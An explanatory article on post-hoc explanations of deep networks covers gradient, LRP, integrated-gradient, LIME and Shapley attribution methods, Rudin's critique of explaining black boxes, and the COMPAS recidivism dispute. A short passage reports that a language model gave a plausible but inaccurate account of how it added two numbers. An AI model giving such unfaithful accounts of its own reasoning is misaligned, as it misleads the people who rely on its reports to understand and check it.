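# Post-hoc explanations of deep networks and whether they show how a decision was made

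## What is a post-hoc explanation of a deep network?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced by a separate procedure that runs after training and does not change the model. People mostly want these explanations for deep neural networks, the machine-learning models behind image recognition and chatbots, because a deep network gives its answer without reasons. The best-known kind is a heatmap over a photograph, with bright colours on the regions that mattered most to the network's label. Since at least the mid-2010s, researchers have argued over whether these heatmaps show how the network reached its decision or only which parts of the photograph the decision depended on.

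### Layers and weights

A deep network is a chain of layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a neuron as taking the outputs of the previous layer, adding them up with a weight on each, and passing the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common function turns negative sums into zero. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It compares the network's output with the right answer, nudges each weight in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples.

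In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained an image classifier, typical of its time, on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The classifier runs the pixels of a new photograph through five convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors across the image. It then uses layers in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the layer before. It ends with 1,000 scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

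Suppose a network labels an image "Siberian husky" and someone asks why. We can inspect every weight, but the final layer alone has about four million (4,096 inputs times 1,000 classes). A weight near the start of the network acts on the brightness of a few neighbouring pixels, and whether that raises or lowers the husky score depends on what all the later layers do with the result. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, a chapter from a course on interpretability, attributes the difficulty to long computations that are hard to follow and to inputs, single pixels, that mean very little on their own. A short formula that predicts illness from age and heart rate has neither problem.

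*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a strict standard for transparency, under which a person should be able to take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. No one could do that for the husky example. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that there was "little insight into the internal operation" of these networks even as they broke records, and that without such insight, finding better ones came down to trial and error.

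### What a network computes, and how

The function a network computes is the full pairing of inputs with outputs, such as one photograph with "husky" and another with "flute". The decision process is the series of internal steps that leads from an input to its output. Two systems can compute the same function through different processes.

In mental arithmetic, two people can reach the same answer by different steps. To add 36 and 59, a schoolchild might add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and arrive at 95, while a shopkeeper might add 60 and take 1 away. Both methods work for every sum, so a list of correct answers, however long, can't show an observer who used which. Their mistakes and timing might, but those are extra evidence about the steps.

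Networks can also learn different procedures for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The networks usually learned to place the numbers around a circle. Some then added the two numbers' angles, a procedure the paper calls Clock. Others took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and found which slice of the circle it fell in, which the paper calls Pizza. Small changes to the architecture or the starting weights were enough to change which of the two a network learned, and some networks ran several procedures in parallel.

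Both kinds of network add, but Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart partly from the scores behind the answers. When two numbers sit almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint lies near the centre, where all the slices meet, so a Pizza network gives the right answer a weaker score. A Clock network's scores don't depend on the distance between the numbers in this way. The two networks therefore compute the same function if only the winning answer counts as the output, but slightly different functions if all the scores count. The difference in scores is only a clue to the process, and Zhong and colleagues could interpret it because they already had two candidate procedures and knew what scores each would produce.

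In a later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out one abstract algorithm. In their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the number where the sets overlap. They compare this to two programmers building the same standard search procedure, one with a linked list and the other with a queue, who use the same strategy but end up with different compiled code. Both papers can be right, because whether two systems follow the same process depends on how finely one describes the steps. Anyone who offers to show "the" decision process therefore has to say at what level of detail.

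### Kinds of explanation

Lipton distinguishes how a model works from what else we can learn from it, and puts post-hoc explanations in the second category. The people who develop the methods have often made the same distinction. Montavon and colleagues say they use "understanding" to mean a functional understanding, which characterises the model's behaviour without trying to explain its inner workings. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, likewise write that post-hoc methods aim to reveal how a model behaved, and why, rather than how it functions. Many of the methods use the network's weights to produce their result, but the result is still a statement about inputs and outputs.

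The most common such statement is an attribution, which gives each input feature a score meant to measure how much that feature contributed to one output. The features may be pixels, words or the entries on a loan application. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap over its pixels. Simonyan and colleagues produced an early one by ranking the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score of a chosen class. Zeiler and Fergus used a cruder method. They covered one part of the photograph with a grey square, noted how far the score fell, and repeated this with the square in other positions. For a photograph the network had labelled "Pomeranian", the resulting map showed that the label depended heavily on the dog's face.

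Other methods build a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the outputs of the original. The standard example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain one output, LIME makes many altered copies of the input by greying out patches of the image or deleting words, and runs the original model on each copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original input most heavily. The small model's weights are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

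LIME's explanations are local, meaning they cover one output or the model's behaviour close to one input. A global explanation covers the whole model. Neither can replace the other, because a feature that matters a great deal across all cases may be irrelevant to a particular case, and vice versa. For example, a lender's model might rely on income for nearly every applicant but reject one because of a recent bankruptcy. Saliency maps are also local. To get closer to a global explanation, Simonyan and colleagues generated an artificial image that maximised the network's score for one class, such as "dog", to show what the network responded to for that class in general. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that a user could get a sense of a whole model from a small, varied selection of local explanations.

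By contrast, designers constrain the form of an inherently interpretable model so that people can follow the model's own computation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a list of three if-then rules that predicts, from age and the number of past crimes, whether someone will be arrested again. Anyone who can read the rules can apply them, without a second model to approximate the first. Rudin wants such models to replace black boxes with post-hoc explanations wherever the stakes are high.

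### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, ask researchers to distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and an explanation can have either quality without the other.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces part of the computation inside the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and one that determines its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't match the steps the researchers traced. By their own estimate, the tracing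 captures only a fraction of the total computation, so other processes may also be involved. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately.

Claude's answer is the model's own account, so it isn't strictly a post-hoc explanation, but Jacovi and Goldberg describe a post-hoc method with the same weakness. Developers attach a text generator to a finished classifier and train the generator on explanations written by people. It learns to produce the kind of reason a person would give, but nothing in that training ties the reason to what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, might take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse in that setting than any other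 kind.

Writers use "faithful" in different senses. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition refers to a reasoning process, but when Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME locally faithful, they mean that the surrogate matches the original model's behaviour near one input. An account of which answers go with which numbers could be faithful to the behaviour of both a Clock network and a Pizza network, but it could not be faithful to both networks' processes, at least at the level of detail where they differ.

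### Who uses them

The available evidence suggests that post-hoc explanations are used mostly by engineers. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) studied how organisations used these methods and found that most deployments served machine learning engineers debugging a model, rather than the people the model affected. That finding is now several years old, but *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommendation systems, still relies on it for the general picture. The study also cites earlier work in which data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools.

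Explanations can help people debug a classifier, as an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it in effect detected snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the image patches that counted towards each label, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

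In medicine, people hope that explanations will let doctors check a model's predictions against what they already know. Lipton describes a model that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They had died less often in the data because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care first would have put them in danger. Scientists, by contrast, hope to learn about the system they are studying, or at least to find a hypothesis worth testing. They train a network on physical, chemical or biological data and then look at which inputs it relies on.

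Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to care about explanations, because they must disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on that rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. One acceptable way to choose the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of other applicants. This is in effect an attribution, with the average applicant as the point of comparison. The commentary adds that a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so the notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without further explanation.

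An applicant who reads those words learns something true and possibly useful, but not whether the model counted her years at the address directly or only in combination with her age and income. Similarly, the students who spotted the snow knew that the classifier depended on it but had to guess how. Does even an accurate list of important inputs show how the decision was made?

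## How do saliency and attribution methods produce their scores?

Attribution methods differ mainly in what they use from the trained network to produce their scores. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) sorts them by the access to the network they need. Some methods only run the network on altered inputs and compare the outputs. Others use activations, which are the values of internal neurons, or gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes.

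Let f(x) be the score that the network gives one class, such as "husky", for the input x, and let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the features of x, such as pixel brightness values. Most methods use the raw score, before the network turns its scores into probabilities, because a class's probability can rise when the other scores fall, even if its own score stays the same.

### Gradients

The simplest method uses the gradient alone. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, in which the size of the weight wᵢ shows how much feature i matters. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel. Very close to one particular photograph, though, it behaves almost like a linear model, and the weights of that model are the partial derivatives of the score:

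∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The derivative of the score with respect to pixel i is the rate at which the score changes when only that pixel changes. If it equals 3, raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. A computer finds the derivatives for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network, much as it finds the weight adjustments during training. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.

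A bright spot on this map marks a place where a tiny change would move the score a lot, up or down. The map doesn't show what a larger change would do, which matters when the score has levelled off, a condition researchers call saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

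A common variant multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value:

xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, the product of the gradient and the input is wᵢxᵢ, the amount that feature i adds to the score. In a deep network, it is the amount the feature would add if the score kept the same slope between xᵢ and 0, which it rarely does. The resulting maps look sharper than maps of the gradient alone, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, because the multiplication copies the image's edges onto the map. A pixel with the value 0 also gets a score of 0, however the network uses it. If 0 stands for black, the map for a black ball on a white background cannot highlight the ball.

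Smilkov and colleagues wanted to fix a different fault, the speckle of seemingly random pixels in raw gradient maps. They shifted a photograph by an amount too small to see and followed the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives swung sharply, even though the network kept labelling the image correctly. Their method, SmoothGrad, therefore averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph:

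(1/N) · Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

N is the number of copies, and εₖ is the random noise added to copy k. The score measures the network's average sensitivity to a pixel across images that look almost the same as this one. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

Smilkov and colleagues had no correct map to compare against, so they judged the results by eye. They also acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide them. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) add that the averaged gradient is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of f, rather than of f itself.

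*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass. Suppose a ReLU neuron received the sum z when the network processed the photograph, and the signal r comes back from the layer above. The ordinary backward pass lets r through if z was positive and replaces it with 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation also requires r to be positive, so it blocks the signal at every neuron whose activity would lower the score.

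Guided backpropagation produces crisp maps, but their values are not a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues note. Roughly, a map shows which pixels raise the class score through neurons that also raise it, and it leaves out the evidence against the class. That quantity is hard to relate to any question someone would ask about a decision. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that the maps for two different animals in the same photograph were almost identical. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the maps hardly changed when they replaced the network's weights with random ones.

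### Activations inside the network

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to tell the two animals apart. It combines gradients with the activations of the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the photograph to a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the picture one learned pattern occurs, and the pattern may be something like a part of an object. In two widely used networks the grids have 14 by 14 cells. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, then adds the maps together:

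αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Aᵏᵢⱼ is the activation of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells, here 196. The weight αₖ is how much the class score changes, on average, when the activation in one cell of map k rises slightly. The ReLU sets cells with a negative total to zero, since they probably belong to other classes. A program then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and overlays it.

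The heatmap shows where the network found patterns that, on average, favour the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. The grid is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" over another kind of cat. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiplied the heatmap by the guided backpropagation map, which brought out the cat's stripes.

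Grad-CAM's averaging discards any difference in a pattern's effect between one part of the picture and another. The heatmap also doesn't show how the earlier layers built the patterns, and the weights αₖ treat all the later layers as linear.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, covers every layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start at the output and call the score f(x) its relevance. They then divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed, and repeat this layer by layer until they reach the pixels. A neuron i in the lower layer ends up with

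Rᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / (Σₕ aₕwₕₖ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢₖ is the weight on its connection to neuron k in the layer above, and Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k. The sum over h covers all the neurons that feed into k.

For example, suppose neuron k has a relevance of 10 and two neurons feed into it, contributing 3 and 1 to its sum. They receive 7.5 and 2.5. If they had contributed 3 and −1, they would receive 15 and −5. Either way the shares add up to 10, so each layer's total stays equal to f(x). When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the division produces very large shares. A variant called the ε-rule prevents this by adding a constant to the denominator. The medical imaging study *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule for the final layer of its tissue classifiers and other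 rules for the layers below. Its maps use red for pixels that favour a class and blue for pixels that count against it.

An LRP score is a pixel's share of f(x) under a particular rule for dividing it up. Bach and colleagues say that the rule is a choice. They define LRP by a set of constraints, which several algorithms can satisfy while giving different results. They construct one rule that keeps the total constant but gives every pixel the same sign, so no pixel can count against the decision. They reject this rule as unrealistic for most problems.

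Although LRP uses the activations and weights of every layer, its map shows only the sum of the relevance that reaches each pixel by many routes. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that in ReLU networks without bias terms, the ε-rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. Computing those scores therefore doesn't require tracing relevance through the layers. Outside this case, LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, which Sundararajan and colleagues consider a fault.

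### Baselines and integrated gradients

Measuring how much a feature contributed requires a point of comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. A network can't be run with a pixel missing, so the analyst picks a baseline x′, an input that represents absence. For photographs, this is often a completely black image.

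Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the photograph gradually brightens. In practice, a computer averages each pixel's gradient over 20 to 300 steps and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. This product estimates how much of the rise in the score to attribute to that pixel.

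This solves the problem with the saturated network. Its gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from x = 0 to x = 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is ½ and x changes by 2, so the attribution is ½ · 2 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

The attributions always account for the whole rise, a property called completeness. If φᵢ is the attribution for feature i, completeness requires that

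φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. For instance, if a photograph scores 0.9 for "husky" and the black baseline image scores 0, the attributions must add up to 0.9. If the baseline is a set of inputs, the average output over the set replaces f(x′). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. Raw gradients have no fixed total, so a pixel's gradient can't be read as a share of the score.

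Integrated gradients also satisfies linearity. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, a · f₁ + b · f₂, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) mentions models that vote as a group as a case where this property is natural to want. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use a version for models that add up a separate function of each feature. It requires each feature's attribution to be what it would be if that feature's function were the whole model. If an insurer adds a charge for a driver's age to a charge for mileage, the attribution for age depends only on the age charge.

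Sundararajan and colleagues looked for axioms, properties that any good attribution method should have, because they could find no test that separated a bad method from a badly behaved network. One natural test is to scramble the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the network's output falls. They object that the output may fall just because the scrambled picture looks like nothing the network saw in training.

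Several of those properties come from economic research on how to share a project's cost among its users. Together, the properties narrow the choice to methods that add up gradients along some path from baseline to input. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values.

The axioms ensure that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, but not that the scores are useful for every purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a user of any complete and linear method may do no better than guessing when predicting how the model would respond to a changed feature.

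The axioms also don't specify which baseline to use. A pixel that matches the baseline scores 0 because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0, so with a black baseline the black ball's pixels again score 0. Some analysts instead use a blurred copy of the photograph or the average of the training images as the baseline. Others average the attributions over many baselines drawn from the training data. Each choice changes the comparison, just as a lender may identify different shortcomings in a refused borrower depending on whether it compares her with the average applicant or the average successful one.

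### Removing features

LIME and Shapley value methods remove features in many combinations and compute scores from the resulting outputs alone, so they need no access to the inside of the network.

LIME, as the flu and husky examples showed, fits a small linear model to altered copies of the input. For a photograph, Ribeiro and colleagues first divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each copy z then corresponds to a list z′ of ones and zeros, with 1 for a patch that stays and 0 for a patch turned grey. LIME looks for the linear model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

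Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The squared term is the small model's error on one copy. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. LIME also limits how many patches g may use so that people can understand the result. The limit is ten in one of the paper's examples.

A patch's weight in g estimates how much the score rises, for images like this one, when the patch is visible instead of grey. Because g is linear, it can't represent a patch that matters only when another is present. Some behaviour can't be explained in terms of patches at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", where no single patch is responsible. They suggest measuring how well g fits the copies and showing users the result, so they can at least see when a linear model is a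 poor match.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the output is the winnings. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Starting with none, we add the features one at a time in a random order and record how much the output changes as each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

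φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order of all the features. The second bracket is the change from adding i to S. Because 20 features can form more than a million sets, most software estimates the values from a sample.

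A network can't run with some of its inputs missing, so v(S) needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define it as the model's expected output given the features in S, and call the resulting scores SHAP values. v is the model's average output when no features are known and f(x) when all of them are, so the scores add up to the difference between the two and satisfy completeness.

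To make the calculation manageable, they often treat the features as independent and fill in missing ones with values from other examples. This can change the scores a great deal. Suppose a model's output is x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Knowing x₂ is then as good as knowing x₁, so the original definition splits the credit equally between them, even though the model ignores x₂. Filling in the features independently gives x₂ no credit, but it requires running the model on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ, which never occur in the data. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers still disagree about which version to use.

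Lundberg and Lee also proved that, for a given v(S), Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score 0, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes in a way that never reduces that feature's contribution. The theorem does not specify v, so the user must choose it.

Kernel SHAP finds Shapley values by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, but weights the altered copies of the input differently. With n features, a copy that keeps s of them gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of n. For four features, the weights are ¼ for copies that keep one, ⅛ for two and ¼ for three. A copy with almost everything removed therefore counts as much as one with almost everything left in, while LIME gives more weight to copies closer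 to the original. The two methods can give the same patch quite different scores just because they weight the copies differently.

### Current use

Sarpong and Commey sort attribution methods into four families. The Shapley family includes SHAP, and the path family includes integrated gradients. The gradient and backpropagation family includes SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, LRP and Grad-CAM. The perturbation family includes LIME and occlusion with a sliding grey square. They call integrated gradients the most widely used path method and Kernel SHAP the default for models that can only be queried.

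The survey is good evidence that these methods are still standard in 2026, although nearly all the work it covers dates from 2024 or earlier. It gives no usage counts, so it can't show which methods people use most. It also lists newer variants, such as a fast way to compute exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees, and an adaptation of LRP to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers also produce attention weights, which some people read as explanations, but this use is disputed.

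Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on choices such as the baseline or the path, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature because it is the smaller one all along the straight line between the baseline and the input. Shapley values split the credit equally because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from 0 to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, even though integrated gradients is their own method.

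### Three functions, one set of scores

Suppose a lender's model looks at two facts about an applicant, whether she has a steady income (x₁) and whether she has lived at her address for a long time (x₂), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model might combine them in any of these ways:

- AND, x₁ · x₂, gives 1 only if both are true.
- OR, x₁ + x₂ − x₁ · x₂, gives 1 if at least one is true.
- The average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, gives half a point for each.

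The applicant has both, so the input is (1, 1), and we take (0, 0) as the baseline. All three functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

| Function | Output at (0,0) | Output at (1,0) | Output at (0,1) | Output at (1,1) | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Gradient at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (0, 0) |
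| Average | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

For integrated gradients, both features equal α at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and each changes by 1 in total. The attribution for x₁ is therefore just the integral of its derivative:

- AND: the derivative is x₂ = α, and ∫₀¹ α dα = ½.
- OR: the derivative is 1 − x₂ = 1 − α, and ∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = ½.
- Average: the derivative is always ½, so the integral is ½.

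For Shapley values, x₁ can arrive first or second, and a feature that hasn't arrived yet is 0. We average the change in output over the two orders:

- AND: f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 0 if x₁ is first, f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 if it is second, and the average is ½.
- OR: the changes are 1 − 0 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0, and the average is ½.
- Average: the changes are ½ − 0 = ½ and 1 − ½ = ½, and the average is ½.

Each function treats x₁ and x₂ alike, so x₂ also gets ½. The result can be derived without integrals, because completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1, and a method that treats interchangeable features equally must give each ½. Any method with both properties will give (½, ½) for every function of this kind, however the function combines the features.

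If the lender tells the applicant that her income and her years at the address each contributed ½, she still can't tell whether she would have got the loan without the long residence. Without it, she would have scored 0 under AND, 1 under OR, and ½ under the average, where the decision would depend on the lender's cut-off. The attribution scores don't show how the features combine. That is a fact about the model's outputs, so she could have learned it by running the model on the other inputs in the table, without knowing its internal steps.

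The gradient does better in that it separates the three functions. At (1, 1) it is (x₂, x₁) = (1, 1) for AND, (1 − x₂, 1 − x₁) = (0, 0) for OR and (½, ½) for the average. For OR, however, it shows no dependence on either feature, although losing both would take the score from 1 to 0. The gradient also can't identify a function in general, because x₁ + x₂ − 1 has the same output and gradient as AND at this input, but its features don't interact.

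LIME's weights depend on σ. If σ is so large that all four combinations count equally, a plain linear fit gives ½ and ½ for all three functions. If σ is small enough that the fit almost ignores (0, 0), the weights approach the gradients in the table.

An analyst can recover some of the lost information by changing the baseline. Sarpong and Commey work through AND with the baseline (1, 0), which compares the applicant with someone who has a steady income but has only just moved in. Integrated gradients now gives (0, 1). The same calculation gives (0, 0) for OR and (0, ½) for the average, so the three functions get different scores with this baseline.

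Some newer methods also score pairs of features. For two features, the pair's score is f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), which is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average. This works well for a lender whose model uses a dozen features, with 66 pairs to look at, but a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has almost 50 million pairs.

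## What exactly does the criticism claim?

Rudin's case against explaining black boxes contains four claims that are easy to run together:

- An explanation of a black box must be wrong, because a perfectly accurate one could replace the model.
- A simpler model can match a black box's predictions while using different features.
- A saliency map shows where in an image the network looks, but not what it does with what is there.
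- Many so-called explanations are really summary statistics of a model's predictions.

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. The four claims need different evidence, and they don't all apply to the same methods.

### "Explanations must be wrong"

Rudin usually uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is meant to replicate most of the original model's behaviour. If a lender had a second model that gave the same output as the original for every applicant, the lender could discard the original. Since people can follow the second model, the original function would have been interpretable all along. An explanation of a true black box must therefore give a different output for at least one input.

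Rudin adds that if an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 per cent, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. This is a little too strong, because anyone who can run both the model and the explanation on the applicant in question can discard the explanation if their outputs differ. Even if the outputs match, the two may have produced them in different ways.

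The argument assumes that the explanation is a model that could replace the network. That is true of a surrogate for the whole network, but less so of LIME, which only has to match the network near one input. A local match can even be exact, because a network built only from weighted sums and ReLUs is linear in a small region around almost any input. A linear model can therefore copy the network in that region, even though it couldn't replace it elsewhere. LIME's fit is usually only approximate, because it uses copies of the image with whole patches greyed out, which fall well outside such a region.

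The argument doesn't apply to a gradient. If the husky score rises at a rate of 3 as one pixel brightens, that is a fact about the network. It couldn't replace the network, because it can't be used to predict the scores of other photographs, but it is still true. A better criticism of gradients is that they are incomplete.

| Method | How its result can be false | What it leaves out even when accurate |
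|---|---|---|
| Surrogate for the whole model | It disagrees with the original on some inputs, or uses features the original ignores | The original's internal steps |
| LIME | The linear model fits the altered copies badly | Interactions between patches, and the steps |
| Gradient | Only through rounding | The effect of larger changes, and the steps |
| Integrated gradients | The computer averages over too few points | How the features combine, and the steps |
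| Shapley values | The software estimates them from too small a sample | How the features combine, and the steps |
| Relevance propagation | Only through rounding, once the analyst has chosen a rule | How the features combine, and the steps |

Most of the errors in the middle column can be measured. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, and using more points if they don't. Checks like this can't supply what is missing from the last column.

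### The same predictions from different features

Rudin's second claim is that a surrogate could mislead people about what the original model uses, even if its predictions matched the original's perfectly. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In the data Rudin has worked with, both are correlated with race. A surrogate could therefore mimic such a model fairly accurately with a rule that predicts arrest because the defendant is black. A judge who read that rule would wrongly believe that the model uses race.

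Her real example is COMPAS, a risk score that courts across the United States use in decisions about bail and parole. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how ProPublica tested the score for bias, using records from Broward County, Florida. Its reporters used a regression on 6,172 defendants to predict who received a medium or high score. It included race, age, sex, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years. With the other factors held constant, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. In its main article, ProPublica wrote that the test had isolated the effect of race. Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

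Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of Northpointe's formula for risk scores. The company's documentation describes a weighted sum of the defendant's age, the age at first arrest and several subscales, all based on 137 items of information. If that were right, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record, would fall along a straight line, but they fell along a curve. The general risk score dropped by about 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

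They then subtracted this curve from everyone's score and tried to predict what remained, with and without race as a feature. Across four statistical methods, adding race never reduced the typical error by more than 0.014 points, from just over 0.5. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They also repeated ProPublica's regression and again found a large effect of race, so the two sides agree that the effect appears but disagree about what it means.

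This does not prove that COMPAS ignores race. Rudin and colleagues say that no one outside the company can verify their hypotheses. They had no data on the subscales for employment, education and drug use, which they expect to correlate strongly with race. Their features predicted the remaining part of the score poorly. Their reconstruction is also a model fitted to the outputs of a black box, so it is open to the same doubt as ProPublica's.

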